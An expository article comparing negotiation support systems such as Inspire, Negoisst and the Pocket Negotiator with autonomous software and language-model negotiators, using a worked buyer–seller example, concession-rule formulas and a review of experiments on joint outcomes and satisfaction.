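# Negotiation support systems versus autonomous negotiating agents

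## What it means for software to advise or to negotiate

A negotiation support system helps people negotiate by scoring offers, displaying progress, carrying messages or suggesting moves, but a person makes every decision. An autonomous negotiator makes, accepts and rejects offers on someone's behalf without needing approval for each move. The principal is the person or firm whose interests the software serves, and the counterpart is the other party, whether human or software.

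Software that advises and software that negotiates can use the same analysis. A program that works out the best counteroffer for a buyer can show it to the buyer or send it straight to the seller. When the program handles the individual moves, the buyer can't use any knowledge they may have that nobody entered into the program, but they also can't ignore good advice, as people often do. Comparing these two effects is mostly a matter for experiment, but the experiments make little sense without some basic ideas from negotiation analysis.

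### A buyer, a seller and three issues

When two parties bargain over price alone, the seller loses every pound the buyer saves. If they bargain over several issues, each can concede something it cares little about in return for something it cares about a lot. Negotiation researchers call this logrolling, and much of what software can contribute is finding such trades.

Suppose a buyer and a seller are negotiating the price, delivery date and warranty length for a machine. Each issue has three possible settings, and the two parties want opposite ends of each issue. Each party divides 100 points among the issues according to how much it cares about them. The buyer puts 50 on price, 40 on delivery and 10 on warranty. The seller puts 50 on price, 10 on delivery and 40 on warranty. A party gets all of an issue's points at its favourite setting, half at the middle setting and none at the far end.

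| Issue | Setting | Buyer's points | Seller's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Low / middle / high | 50 / 25 / 0 | 0 / 25 / 50 |
| Delivery | Fast / middle / slow | 40 / 20 / 0 | 0 / 5 / 10 |
| Warranty | Long / middle / short | 10 / 5 / 0 | 0 / 20 / 40 |

A utility score is a number stating how much a complete package of terms is worth to one party, computed from the preferences that party entered. Here it is a plain weighted sum,

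$$U(x) = \sum_i w_i \, v_i(x_i),$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of issue $i$ and $v_i$ is 1, ½ or 0 depending on the setting. The sum assumes that the issues do not interact: fast delivery is worth 40 to the buyer whatever the warranty. Real preferences can break that assumption, but designers usually make it anyway because it keeps the calculation simple.

Three settings on each of three issues make 27 possible packages. The obvious and seemingly fair compromise is the middle setting on every issue, which gives the buyer 25 + 20 + 5 = 50 and the seller 25 + 5 + 20 = 50. But both sides score 65 if the price stays in the middle, the buyer gets fast delivery and the seller gets a short warranty. No other package gives both sides more than 50.

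A deal is Pareto-efficient when no other deal would make one party better off without making another worse off. The even split fails this test, but the 65–65 package and ten others pass, some of them very lopsided. For example, keeping the same fast delivery and short warranty but dropping the price to its lowest setting gives the buyer 90 and the seller 40.

Would the seller sign that? It depends on the seller's reservation value, the worst deal a party would still accept instead of walking away. Say that each side could get the equivalent of 40 points elsewhere. The joint gain, meaning the total value a deal creates for all parties compared with no deal, is then 100 − 80 = 20 for the even split and 130 − 80 = 50 for the 65–65 package. It is also 50 for the 90–40 package, where the buyer takes all of it and the seller might as well have stayed at home. (Adding one party's points to another's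 takes a liberty, since nothing guarantees that they measure the same thing. Experimenters often get round this by paying participants according to the value they gain.)

People miss the better package partly because neither party can see the other's column of the table. Foroughi, Perkins and Jelassi (1995), in *An Empirical Study of an Interactive, Session-Oriented Computerized Negotiation Support System (NSS)*, collected other reasons from earlier research. Negotiators take issues one at a time, so they never see the possible trade between delivery and warranty. They assume that whatever helps the other side must hurt them. They also fix their positions before looking at the alternatives. Software can help with all three problems, because it scores whole packages and can run through every one of them in an instant. But unless the seller has entered their preferences too, the buyer's program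 has to guess from the seller's offers that warranty matters more than delivery, just as a human buyer would.

### From message channel to delegate

The simplest negotiation software only carries messages. *A Theoretical Perspective of Negotiation Support Systems* (Lim and Benbasat, 1992) describes a support system as a decision aid for each party plus an electronic channel between them, and proposes that the aid and the channel have separate effects. A scoring tool also does the arithmetic shown in the table above. Inspire and Negoisst, two well-known support systems, score offers for the people who negotiate through them.

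Beyond scoring, the same software can take one of three roles, which *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) compared in a trading experiment. An adviser proposes a move and the person decides whether to use it. A coach waits until the person has drafted a move and then comments on it. A delegate acts alone; in this experiment the person could read its reasons but could not veto or change its moves.

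The usual way to describe such a range comes from engineering. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) ranked the ways an operator and a computer can divide the work of controlling an undersea vehicle from a distance. In the familiar ten-level version, the person does everything at level 1. The computer lists the options at level 2, narrows them down at level 3 and recommends one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its recommendation if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person objects. From level 7 upwards it acts first, and the levels differ only in how much it reports afterwards. The negotiation roles fit this scale roughly as follows.

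| Arrangement | What the software does | Who commits to the offer | Nearest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message channel | Carries offers and text | The person | 1 |
| Scoring tool | Rates packages, sometimes ranks them | The person | 1 to 3 |
| Adviser | Proposes a move | The person | 4 or 5 |
| Coach | Comments on the person's draft | The person | No clear place |
| Delegate with a veto period | Acts unless the person objects | The software, by default | 6 |
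| Delegate | Acts alone | The software | 7 or higher |

A software coach is hard to place on the scale because the scale is based on the assumption that the computer generates the options. With a coach, the person generates the options and the computer responds to them.

A single scale also does not show where two arrangements differ. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four functions that designers can automate independently: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. An adviser and a delegate may be identical in the first two and may even make the same choice, but they differ in whether that choice takes effect without a person's consent. In principle, this makes them unusually easy to compare, since an experimenter can hold the analysis fixed and change only the last step.

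Intermediate levels of automation do not necessarily give intermediate results. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) reports an experiment with a dynamic control task in which people and computer did worse when they generated options jointly than when either did so alone. The task was not a negotiation, so the result is only a warning, but it applies to any plan to combine the strengths of a person and a program by giving them the same job.

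The line between support and autonomy has never been clear in the negotiation literature. *e-Negotiation Systems and Software Agents*, by Braun, Brzostowski and colleagues, lists suggesting offers among the capabilities of web-based negotiation systems. Yet when it contrasts these systems with software agents, it calls them passive and says that they do not propose offers. The two statements are hard to reconcile. Who commits to an offer is probably a better test than who thought of it. By that test, a system that comes up with excellent offers is still a support system if a person has to send them.

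A principal need not delegate a whole negotiation to software. Braun and colleagues would give software the well-defined and structured parts, such as presenting offers, looking up similar cases and alerting the principal when the talks breach a preset condition. The principal would handle ambiguous issues and decisions about the relationship. Kersten and Lai (2021), in *E-Negotiations*, point out that a human agent may need incentives to work for the principal's interests, while software does not, but that a principal can hardly expect software to cope with the unforeseen as a human agent can. Language models have made that limitation less severe, since they can respond to arguments and proposals that no programmer listed beforehand, though they may not do so reliably.

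### Joint outcome, satisfaction and errors

Any claim that one arrangement works better than another has to specify the measure. Research on these systems offers three, and they do not always rank the arrangements in the same order.

Joint outcome is the joint gain, which trading experiments call surplus. Researchers often express it as a share of the most that the parties could have achieved. In the example the maximum is 50, so the even split, with a gain of 20, achieves 40 per cent. Zhu and colleagues scale their results this way to compare games with different amounts at stake. The measure does not reflect how the parties divide the gain. A buyer who pays for a delegate presumably wants 90 points rather than 65, but the joint gain is 50 either way, so researchers also need to track each party's own score.

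Satisfaction, or subjective value, is how content negotiators are with the terms, the process, the relationship and their own conduct. Researchers measure it with questionnaires. It matters in practice because a supplier who feels cheated may be slow to help when a machine breaks down, and people stop using a system they dislike, however good its deals.

Errors are harder to define, because a bad result can follow from a sensible decision. The clear cases are accepting a deal below one's reservation value, refusing a deal that beats every realistic alternative, and misreading or misstating the terms. Errors in the preferences are less visible. Suppose the buyer in the example accidentally swaps two entries, putting 10 on delivery and 40 on warranty. The software scores the 65-point package at 25 + 10 + 0 = 35, below the buyer's reservation value of 40, and refuses it. It would accept a middle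 price with slow delivery and a middle warranty, which it scores at 45, although the package is really worth 30 to the buyer. The seller, who gets 55 from this package, would agree to it.

If the software were an adviser, the buyer would see a recommendation to accept slow delivery and might well question it, whereas a delegate would close the deal. But a buyer who can catch this mistake can also reject a good recommendation. Suppose the buyer entered everything correctly, and the adviser recommends the 65-point package. The buyer sees a short warranty, feels this is giving in, and asks for the middle setting on all three issues. This override, a person's decision to change, ignore or reject the software's recommendation, leaves each side 15 points worse off.

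The measures can disagree for several reasons. Negotiators know how the talks felt but seldom know what better deal they missed, so a pair who settled at 50–50 may be happy with the result. Averages hide rare bad deals: a delegate that earns its principal 65 points in nine deals out of ten and 30 in the tenth averages 61.5, well above the even split, but still makes one deal in ten that is worse than no deal. People also value control for its own sake. Zhu and colleagues' participants most often named the adviser as the role they would choose for another game, although the groups with access to a delegate had the highest average surplus.

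An older experiment shows a similar split. Foroughi and colleagues describe a 1988 study by Jones in which a computer suggested contracts to both parties after 12 minutes of face-to-face bargaining. The suggestions raised joint outcomes when the parties' interests conflicted only slightly, though those talks took longer. When the conflict was sharp, the parties found the climate more collaborative with the computer than without it, but low-conflict pairs did not. Whether the system seems better suited to easy or hard negotiations therefore depends on whether it is judged by the contracts or the questionnaires.

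### A short history

Computer models first helped individual negotiating sides in the 1960s, and some were later used in diplomacy. Sebenius (1982), in *The computer as mediator*, examined four policy negotiations in which analysts used such models, including the Law of the Sea talks, and found that a model could do some of a mediator's work if the parties thought it independent and credible. It could suggest joint gains, and it could help delegates move from a position without conceding to an opponent, because they could say that the analysis had convinced them. In the early 1980s researchers began to build negotiation support systems proper, extending the decision support systems that managers already had. Few of these connected the two sides. According to Foroughi and colleagues, most were "backroom processors" that served a mediator or one party. The systems also needed a lot of input,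 and managers with little experience of computers tended to hand them over to analysts, which Braun and colleagues count among the reasons so few people used them.

The web removed some of these obstacles. After Inspire went online in July 1996, people in different countries could negotiate through the same system from an ordinary browser, and researchers could collect data on their negotiations. In the same decade, computer scientists were developing software agents that would buy and sell over the internet on a user's behalf. The agents' reasoning ranged from a few if-then rules to neural networks.

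Since 2023 researchers have been testing negotiators that run on large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to read and write prose. Earlier agents mostly exchanged structured offers. A language model can also argue, explain and answer objections, and its principal can instruct it in plain words, without a table of weights. In some recent studies, people write the instructions and the models bargain with each other. Language models have also made it easier to switch a system between roles. Zhu and colleagues built their adviser, coach and delegate as thin layers over one model. The large AI companies now sell agents that act for a user without approval at each step.

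Tool AI supplies analysis for people to act on, while agent AI chooses and carries out actions itself. People disagree about how much performance is lost by keeping a person between the analysis and the action, and how much safety that person adds. Researchers can study both questions in negotiation by varying whether a person stands between the two and measuring the value of the deals and the mistakes made.

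## How support systems and autonomous negotiators work

### Inspire

*Supporting International Negotiation with a WWW-Based System* (Kersten and Noronha, 1997) explains the design of Inspire, which scores offers from the start but suggests none until the parties have a deal. Its standard case is a sale of bicycle parts with 180 possible packages, made up of four issues: price, delivery time, payment time and the policy on returning defective parts. The two parties often live in different time zones and are seldom online together, so the system stores each move until the other side logs on.

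Before the offers begin, each user enters their preferences in three steps. They first rate the issues by importance. In the machine example, the buyer might put 60 points on price, 30 on delivery and 10 on warranty. The user then rates the options within each issue. Finally, Inspire displays several complete packages and the user rates each one as a whole. These ratings can correct the earlier ones, since a buyer who rated delivery as minor may find that every package with slow delivery looks bad.

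Nobody wants to rate 180 packages, or even 27. Inspire therefore picks a few by an orthogonal design, a way of choosing combinations that allows the effect of each option to be separated from the others. For three issues with three settings each, nine packages are enough. Each setting appears in three of them, once with each setting of every other issue. Inspire then uses linear regression to find the option values that best fit the ratings:

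$$R(P) = c + \sum_i \sum_j u_{ij}\,x_{ij} + e$$

Here $R(P)$ is the user's rating of package $P$, $c$ is a constant, $x_{ij}$ is 1 if the package contains option $j$ of issue $i$ and 0 otherwise, $u_{ij}$ is the value of that option, and $e$ is the part of the rating not explained by the sum.

Suppose the buyer gives the three packages with fast delivery 100, 70 and 40 points, and the three with slow delivery 50, 35 and 5. Prices and warranties balance out across the two groups, so the difference between the groups' average ratings, 70 and 30, must come from delivery. Fast delivery is therefore worth 40 points more than slow delivery, although the buyer first said 30. If the other ratings follow the same pattern, price comes out at 50 and warranty at 10, the same weights used throughout the example. One careless rating has a limited effect. If the buyer had given the 70-point package 76 points,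 fast delivery would come out at 42.

The regression gives each option its own value, so the middle option need not be worth half as much as the best one. For an issue such as price, where figures between the listed options make sense, Inspire interpolates linearly between the values of those options.

Once the negotiation starts, the buyer builds an offer by choosing a value for each issue from a menu, and sees the offer's score before sending it. The buyer can send text with the offer or separately. A formal offer must name a value for every issue (Cray and Kersten, 1999, *Negotiating Inefficient Compromises*), so partial offers have to be sent as messages. If the buyer writes that it might accept a short warranty in return for fast delivery, Inspire delivers the message but cannot score it.

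A history graph plots both sides' offers over time, all on the user's own scale. Kersten and Noronha explain that it leaves out the counterpart's scores because those preferences are private and points are not comparable between people. The graph can therefore mislead users about their counterpart's intentions. If the seller moves from a short warranty to a middle one, the seller loses 20 points, but the line on the buyer's graph rises by only 5. In a real negotiation that Kersten and Noronha describe, a user called "ldias" made a fourth offer that was worse for him than his third, and regarded it as a concession. On the graph of his counterpart, "misty", it looked like a step backwards. She concluded that he was hardening his position and quickly accepted, although both would have done better with his third offer. Kersten and Noronha found this pattern very common.

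Users can also change their ratings while they negotiate. Some did so frequently, apparently to get a graph with high final scores. Because new ratings can raise the score of an unchanged deal, an Inspire score is a less stable measure than it looks.

The post-settlement stage begins once the parties reach an agreement. In this stage, the system proposes packages that are better for at least one party and worse for neither. This is the first time the software uses both parties' preferences together. If the agreement is already Pareto-efficient, the negotiation ends. Otherwise, Inspire asks both parties whether they want it to search for a better agreement, and if both say yes, it displays up to five efficient alternatives. They can accept one of these or propose others, and neither can end up worse off than under the existing agreement.

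Suppose the buyer and seller of the machine have settled on the even split, worth 50 points to each. This agreement is inefficient, so the stage begins. Inspire would show both parties a single proposal, the package worth 65 points to each, because it is the only one that would make at least one party better off and neither worse off. If either refuses, the even split stands. Most of the negotiators Cray and Kersten studied declined to reopen an inefficient deal.

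Inspire freezes the ratings at this point. Kersten and Noronha explain that if one party could still change them, an inefficient agreement might then count as efficient, and the stage would end for no reason the other party could see.

### Negoisst

Inspire carries messages but does not process their content. Negoisst, which researchers at the University of Hohenheim in Germany develop, requires the sender to give each message a type. According to the university's *Negoisst* page, the types include request, offer, counter-offer, question, clarification, acceptance and rejection. The design draws on speech-act theory, which treats an utterance as something a person does. "We can deliver in May," for example, may be an offer that binds the seller or a non-binding answer to a question. Negoisst keeps binding messages strictly separate from non-binding ones, which its developers compare to talk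 at a coffee bar.

Negoisst also links words in the free text to items on a formal agenda. If the seller takes "delivery" to mean the day the machine leaves the factory and the buyer thinks it means the day it arrives, a link to one shared definition may expose the difference before anyone signs. The system uses the same links for document management. It drafts a contract from the terms the parties have settled, and according to the University of Hohenheim's *Negoisst* project description, the contract refers back to individual decisions in the negotiation. The parties can add issues to the agenda as they negotiate, which Inspire's fixed cases do not allow.

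Negoisst scores offers much as Inspire does. It estimates preferences from a similar mix of direct ratings and package ratings, shows each offer's score as a percentage, and updates the score while the user is still writing. *A Survey of Decision Support Mechanisms for Negotiation* (Aydoğan and Jonker, 2023) reports that Negoisst can also give a range of scores for an incomplete offer. In the example, a buyer who asks for fast delivery and a long warranty but leaves the price open would see a score of 50 to 100 per cent.

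Schoop, Jertila and List (2003) proposed Negoisst, a system to support human negotiators in complex electronic negotiations. They contrasted it with the dominant approach of the time, which aimed to automate negotiation, for instance through auctions. They argued that electronic negotiations range from simple exchanges of offers to complex communication about whole packages of products and services. They tested the system on negotiations in the construction industry. Their argument is a good reason not to reduce a complex deal to a series of bids, but a weaker reason to have people do the talking. This distinction mattered little in 2003, because no software could hold the conversation. Negoisst itself now includes automated negotiators for purposes such as training.

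### Agents that advise

Other designers use an agent to assist the negotiator. In *Negotiation Support Systems and Software Agents in E-Business Negotiations*, Kersten and Lo (2001) warned that experiments with trading agents had shown that they could behave destructively, and that most such agents could take part in auctions but not in complex business negotiations. In response, they presented Aspire, which combines Inspire with an agent that follows the negotiation and advises the user.

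Accounts of Aspire's advice differ. Wu (2021), in *Design science research approach in studying e-negotiations*, writes that Aspire recommended offers automatically. Aydoğan and Jonker write that it neither generated nor criticised offers, and that it gave text advice meant to teach users how their explanations might affect the other side. The designers' own summary fits the second account better. In *Aspire*, Kersten and Lo (2003) describe an agent that helps people use the system, interprets what they are doing and gives advice on method.

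eAgora, an online marketplace with an agent built in, certainly did both. Chen, Vahidov and Kersten (2005), in *Agent-supported negotiations in the e-marketplace*, introduced it as a system whose agent generates and critiques offers. The user selects a style: competitive, collaborative, compromising or accommodating. The agent then puts forward five possible offers, comments on the user's drafts (warning, for example, that a draft concedes too much) and comments on what the counterpart sends. In the terms used earlier, it is an adviser and a coach at once. It provides all this without waiting for a request. Aydoğan and Jonker explain that the designers preferred five suggestions to one because the preference model only approximates what the user wants. People who tried eAgora asked for more, including partial automation of the negotiation.

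eAgora's suggestions rest on the user's preferences alone, and the machine example shows what this can miss. Exactly five packages are worth between 65 and 75 points to the buyer. The seller would score 25 from two of them, 45 from another two and 65 from the last. A list ranked by the buyer's score would put that last package at the bottom, although it is the only one of the five that the seller would prefer to the even split.

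The Pocket Negotiator, from Delft University of Technology, deals with this by asking the user to describe the counterpart's preferences too. Jonker, Aydoğan and colleagues (2017), in *An Introduction to the Pocket Negotiator*, set out how it works. The user starts with interests, the underlying reasons for wanting anything from the deal, and uses sliders to show how much each interest matters and how much each issue contributes to it. The weight of issue $i$ is then

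$$w_i = \sum_n w_n\,w(n,i),$$

where $w_n$ is the weight of interest $n$ and $w(n,i)$ is the share of that interest which depends on issue $i$. Say the buyer cares equally about staying within budget and keeping the factory running. The budget depends entirely on price, while the running of the factory depends 80 per cent on delivery and 20 per cent on warranty. Price gets 0.5, delivery 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and warranty 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. These are the same weights as before, but this buyer never had to say what a warranty is worth in points.

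Using both profiles, the program maps the possible deals, with the user's score on one axis and the counterpart's estimated score on the other, and marks the packages it estimates to be efficient. *Bidding Support by the Pocket Negotiator Improves Negotiation Outcomes* (Aydoğan and Jonker, 2023) describes three ways to build an offer: setting each issue by hand, clicking a marked package, or pressing a button for a suggestion. Only efficient packages are clickable, which steers the user away from inefficient ones without forbidding them.

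The Pocket Negotiator's suggestions come from an autonomous negotiator. The Delft group had already built GENIUS, an environment in which researchers run automated negotiators against each other, and strategies from GENIUS need only small changes to work in the Pocket Negotiator. The user picks a strategy, such as conceding early, conceding only near the deadline, or responding to the counterpart's concessions. The agent also advises when to accept and when to walk away, but the user decides.

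Jonker and colleagues argued that a person should stay involved because, although computers cope better with a large number of possible deals, only people can work out what those deals should contain, by exploring their interests together. In their view, artificial intelligence could not handle negotiation alone because of the meanings and emotions involved. Still, automated negotiators can exchange some 3,000 bids in a normal-sized case, and the group suggested that the software might one day do most of the bargaining and consult its user occasionally.

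### Inside an autonomous negotiator

An autonomous negotiator needs a protocol, which sets who may send what and when. It also needs a model of its principal's preferences, an estimate of the counterpart's preferences, a rule for making offers, a rule for accepting them, and a deadline. The agents that the Pocket Negotiator borrows have separate modules for making offers, accepting them and estimating the counterpart's preferences, and designers can recombine these modules.

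Not every agent has all five. Kasbah, an online marketplace built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1990s, handled only price. As Braun and colleagues describe it, a seller entered an asking price, the lowest acceptable price, the desired date of sale and one of three curves for lowering the price over time. Buying agents made bids, and selling agents accepted or rejected them. The designers kept it this simple so that people would understand and accept it. A user could also tell the agent to ask for approval before closing a deal.

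The preference model can be the same table of points that a support system uses. The estimate of the counterpart is harder, because the counterpart has every reason to keep its table to itself. One method is Bayesian learning, which starts from several hypotheses and revises their probabilities after each move:

$$P(H_i \mid e) = \frac{P(H_i)\,P(e \mid H_i)}{\sum_k P(H_k)\,P(e \mid H_k)}$$

Suppose the buyer's agent starts out treating it as equally likely that the seller cares mainly about warranty or mainly about delivery. The seller then improves the delivery date but does not move on warranty. If a warranty-minded seller would do that 80 per cent of the time and a delivery-minded one 20 per cent, the probability that the seller cares mainly about warranty rises from 50 to 80 per cent. A second move of the same kind raises it to 94 per cent. Bayes' rule produces these results but does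 not supply the 80 and 20 per cent estimates. Braun and colleagues note that estimating such figures with ordinary statistics usually takes a lot of data, and a seller who knows the method can mislead the agent by holding out on an unimportant issue.

For offers, Braun and colleagues give a family of rules that depend on time. The share of its room for concession that the agent has used by time $t$ is

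$$F(t) = k + (1-k)\left(\frac{\min(t,T)}{T}\right)^{1/\varphi},$$

where $T$ is the deadline, $k$ sets the opening offer and $\varphi$ sets the pace. If $\varphi$ is 1, the agent concedes steadily. Below 1 it barely moves until the deadline approaches, a tactic named after Lemuel Boulware, a General Electric executive who made unions one offer and resisted changing it. An agent with $\varphi$ above 1 is a "conceder" and gives away most of its room early.

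The rule can set a price directly. With several issues, one option is to apply it to each issue separately, but if all of them move at the same pace, the buyer's agent passes through the middle setting on everything, which is the wasteful 50–50 deal. It does better to apply the rule to the score of the whole package. Say the buyer's target falls from 100 points to the reservation value of 40 over ten rounds, with $k = 0$:

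$$\text{target}(t) = 100 - 60\,F(t)$$

In each round, the agent offers the package that it estimates is best for the seller among those that meet its own target. The table shows the target and then the offer, with the buyer's points before the seller's, assuming this estimate is right.

| Round | Steady (φ = 1) | Boulware (φ = 0.2) | Conceder (φ = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94: offers 95–20 | 100: offers 100–0 | 62: offers 65–65 |
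| 5 | 70: offers 70–45 | 98: offers 100–0 | 48: offers 65–65 |
| 7 | 58: offers 65–65 | 90: offers 90–40 | 44: offers 45–70 |
| 9 | 46: offers 65–65 | 65: offers 65–65 | 41: offers 45–70 |
| 10 | 40: offers 40–90 | 40: offers 40–90 | 40: offers 40–90 |

Under the simplest acceptance rule, an agent accepts any offer that meets the same target. If the seller's agent also concedes steadily over ten rounds, the two agree on the 65–65 package in round 6, when both targets have fallen to 64. A conceding buyer that moves first in each round does worse against a Boulware seller. They settle in round 9, with 45 points for the buyer and 70 for the seller.

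The deadline can matter more than either rule. A Boulware buyer with ten rounds agrees on a 65–65 package with the steady seller in round 9. If the buyer has twelve rounds and the seller still has ten, the buyer's target in round 10 is still 76 while the seller's has dropped to 40, so the seller's agent accepts the 90–40 package. The buyer gains 25 points and the seller loses 25 because of the two extra rounds, even though neither side's preferences or outside alternatives have changed.

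Designers can set the numbers automatically instead of by hand. Some let large populations of strategies bargain with each other, keep and modify the successful ones, and repeat. Others use reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries out tactics and gradually favours those that led to good deals. Braun and colleagues say the main disadvantage of reinforcement learning is that it requires many trials.

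### A language model with a written brief

A language model can start negotiating without any of this machinery. The buyer could write that price matters most, fast delivery nearly as much and the warranty hardly at all, that a comparable machine is available elsewhere, and that the deal must close by Friday. The model generates its next message from this brief and the messages so far. All five parts are still present in some sense, but the preferences and the deadline are written as sentences, and the other three are not separate components unless a designer adds them.

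A language model's main advantage over a rule-based agent is that it can handle terms that weren't defined in advance. Suppose the seller offers to train the buyer's staff for free if the buyer takes the slower delivery. The rule-based agent has no entry for training, so it would either ignore the offer or score it only as slow delivery. A language model can request the length of the training, weigh the training against the delay and reply with a package that includes it.

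A model working from a written brief lacks the guarantees of a rule-based agent. The rule-based agent checks every package against a numerical reservation value, so it never accepts one that it scores below that value, such as 39. The model has to interpret an instruction like "walk away rather than accept a poor deal", and two runs with the same brief may end differently. "Nearly as much" could mean 40 points or 45. The model may also reveal the buyer's alternative to persuade the seller, whereas an agent that sends only packages can reveal information only through the offers it makes.

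Designers can combine a language model with an ordinary program. The model writes the messages and reads the replies, while the program scores each package and blocks any acceptance below the reservation value. This restores the guarantee for issues in the scoring table, but the table still omits the staff training. A person or program has to decide what the training is worth, which requires knowing what the principal wants.

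### What both kinds have in common

Support systems and autonomous negotiators both rely on the principal to supply preferences, whether as ratings, sliders or a page of instructions, and both make mistakes if these are wrong. Neither can remove the parties' reasons for hiding information.

Suppose the buyer and seller now bargain over price alone, and each enters a private figure into a program that sets the price halfway between the two. The machine is worth £13,000 to the buyer, and the seller would accept £11,000. If both enter these figures, the price is £12,000. If the buyer enters £12,000 instead, the price falls to £11,500 and the buyer saves £500. But the buyer does not know the seller's figure. If it were £12,500, the buyer's £12,000 would be too low for a deal, and the two would miss a sale worth £500 to them together.

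Better software cannot, in general, ensure that every worthwhile deal is made. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no bargaining procedure can guarantee a sale whenever the buyer values the item more than the seller does, and only then. The proof assumes one buyer, one seller and one indivisible item. Each party knows only its own value for the item, and the two values are independent. Each value may lie anywhere in a continuous range, and the ranges overlap, so neither party can be certain that a worthwhile deal exists. Both parties pursue their own expected gain in money, either may refuse to take part, and no outsider covers a shortfall.

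If the buyer's and the seller's values are each equally likely to fall anywhere between £10,000 and £14,000, even the best possible procedure produces a sale only when the buyer's value is at least £1,000 above the seller's. On average, it loses about 16 per cent of the possible gain.

The limit applies only under the theorem's conditions. If both parties knew that the machine was worth more than £12,000 to the buyer and less than that to the seller, they could fix the price at £12,000 and never miss a deal. A marketplace willing to lose money could pay the parties enough to make honesty worthwhile. People may also tell the truth even when lying would earn them more. But the theorem applies whether a person or a program chooses the figures, so replacing an adviser with a delegate does not avoid the limit.

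The theorem covers a single item at a single price, but the temptation to misstate preferences is at least as strong when there are several issues. A buyer who hardly cares about the warranty can pretend to care a great deal, then give it up for a lower price. In a system that collects both sides' preferences, such as Inspire, the parties face the same temptation when they enter their ratings. Inspire limits the effect of false ratings by waiting until the parties have a deal before it proposes alternatives, and by treating that deal as the minimum. A false rating may still hide a better package or skew the list of proposals, but it cannot leave the other party with a worse deal than the one they already have.

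## Experiments in which software advises human negotiators

Researchers usually test negotiation support by having people bargain over an invented case with and without the software and then scoring the deals. The experimenters assign the preferences, so they know exactly what each deal is worth to each side. The result depends a good deal on what information and tools the people without the software have, and on whether the case gives the two sides anything to trade.

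### Better deals when there is something to trade

*Using computers to realize joint gains in negotiations* (Rangaswamy and Shell, 1997) reported one of the clearest improvements. The system it tested, Negotiation Assistant, helped each party analyse its own preferences, scored the offers, and suggested improvements once the parties had a deal. In a simulated sale, 29 of the 68 pairs who used it (43 per cent) reached an "integrative" settlement, one that exploits trades between issues, compared with 4 of the 34 pairs (12 per cent) who negotiated face to face or by e-mail. Chance would rarely produce so large a gap, but more than half of the supported pairs still did not reach an integrative settlement.

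However, the comparison changed several things at once. Users of the system had scores, a structured procedure and a second chance after agreement, and they typed instead of talking. Typing may help a little by itself. *Look at me when you say that* (1999) compared talks in person with talks by computer and offered no other support. The computer-mediated agreements were somewhat more integrative and significantly more equal.

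*Negotiation Support Systems in Budget Negotiations* (Wolfe and Murthy, 2005) is open to the same doubt. In the experiment, supervisors and subordinates negotiated a performance budget for the subordinate. When the supervisor's expectations did not match what the subordinate could do, face-to-face talks broke down significantly more often than talks on a support system. The system's support may explain the difference, but so may the fact that the two people using it were not in the same room.

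*Computer-Supported Negotiations* (Goh, Teo and colleagues, 2000) reports an experiment in which 46 pairs of undergraduates played the buyer and seller of turbochargers. They negotiated price, quantity, delivery and warranty, and all used the same messaging system. Half of the pairs could only send messages. The others also had a calculator that scored any contract they typed in, and a generator that ranked all 784 possible contracts and displayed the best three, using the user's own points and an estimate of the other side's. All participants had their own points on paper and had practised adding them up, and the researchers paid them in cash according to their scores. The software therefore did the arithmetic and searching for users, without giving them new information about their own interests.

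In one version of the experiment, the parties had different priorities, as in the machine example. The buyer cared most about quantity and the seller about price. In the other version, both parties gave the issues similar weights, so one side's gain was almost exactly the other's loss.

| Average result | Different priorities, messages only | Different priorities, with support | Similar priorities, messages only | Similar priorities, with support |
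|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint score | 117.8 | 129.8 | 100.3 | 102.8 |
| Distance from the nearest efficient deal | 8.3 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| Gap between the two parties' scores | 13.8 | 10.8 | 6.8 | 6.8 |

When negotiators had different priorities, the improvements in joint score and efficiency were statistically significant. No improvement was significant when their priorities were similar and the software had no trades to find. Jones's 1988 experiment, from which Goh and colleagues adapted their case, had produced the same pattern.

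Support also made the results more uniform. The standard deviation of the joint score fell from 12.2 to 4.5 when the parties had different priorities, so the benefit seems to have come largely from preventing poor deals. Supported pairs took longer to agree. Goh and colleagues think that unaided pairs stopped as soon as they had something acceptable, whereas the tools raised people's expectations and gave them a direction to search in.

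Whether support makes deals fairer depends on how fairness is measured. The gap between the parties' scores did not shrink significantly, but supported deals came much closer to the Nash bargaining solution, the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their outside alternatives. Among the turbocharger pairs with different priorities, the average distance from this solution fell from 16.6 to 7.1. In the machine example, where each side can get 40 points elsewhere, the even split gives a product of 10 × 10 = 100 and the 65–65 package gives 25 × 25 = 625. The 90–40 package gives zero, because the seller gains nothing. The product depends on both efficiency and balance, so coming closer to the Nash solution does not show that the deals became more equal.

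Earlier experiments mostly had similar results. Goh and colleagues report that Delaney, Foroughi and Perkins found in 1997 that computer support gave pairs with room to trade higher joint outcomes and more balanced contracts. Foroughi and colleagues' 1995 experiment is less consistent with this pattern, because its support system also helped when conflict was high. Aydoğan and Jonker cite a later study in which Foroughi and two co-authors attributed better and more balanced contracts to the decision aid, and better attitudes to the electronic channel. If so, the aid and the channel have separate effects, as Lim and Benbasat had proposed, and a system can improve contracts without improving negotiators' attitudes.

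### Scores without suggestions

An experiment with Negoisst found no such gain. Schoop, van Amelsvoort and colleagues (2013), in *The Interplay of Communication and Decisions in Electronic Negotiations*, gave every pair the system's communication features, including its message types and links to a shared agenda. For 37 pairs, the system also scored offers and plotted them on a history graph, while 19 pairs did not have these features. The participants, students at four European universities, had two weeks to negotiate seven issues in a joint venture between an Austrian engine company and a Ukrainian manufacturer.

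Among the pairs who reached a deal, the two parties' scores added up to 1.06 on average in both groups, where 1 is the most that either party alone could get. Supported pairs were no more likely to agree, and their contracts were not significantly more balanced. Every settlement was inefficient, with or without the scores, so both groups could have done better.

The scores changed how people talked. The researchers divided each transcript into single thoughts and sorted these units by type. Negotiators with scores exchanged 272 units on average, compared with 154 for the others. They devoted a larger share of these units to stating and defending positions and to negative emotions, and a smaller share to concessions and appeals to fairness. But they also exchanged more social messages in total, and their messages fitted an integrative strategy better, so the scores did not simply make people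 more combative.

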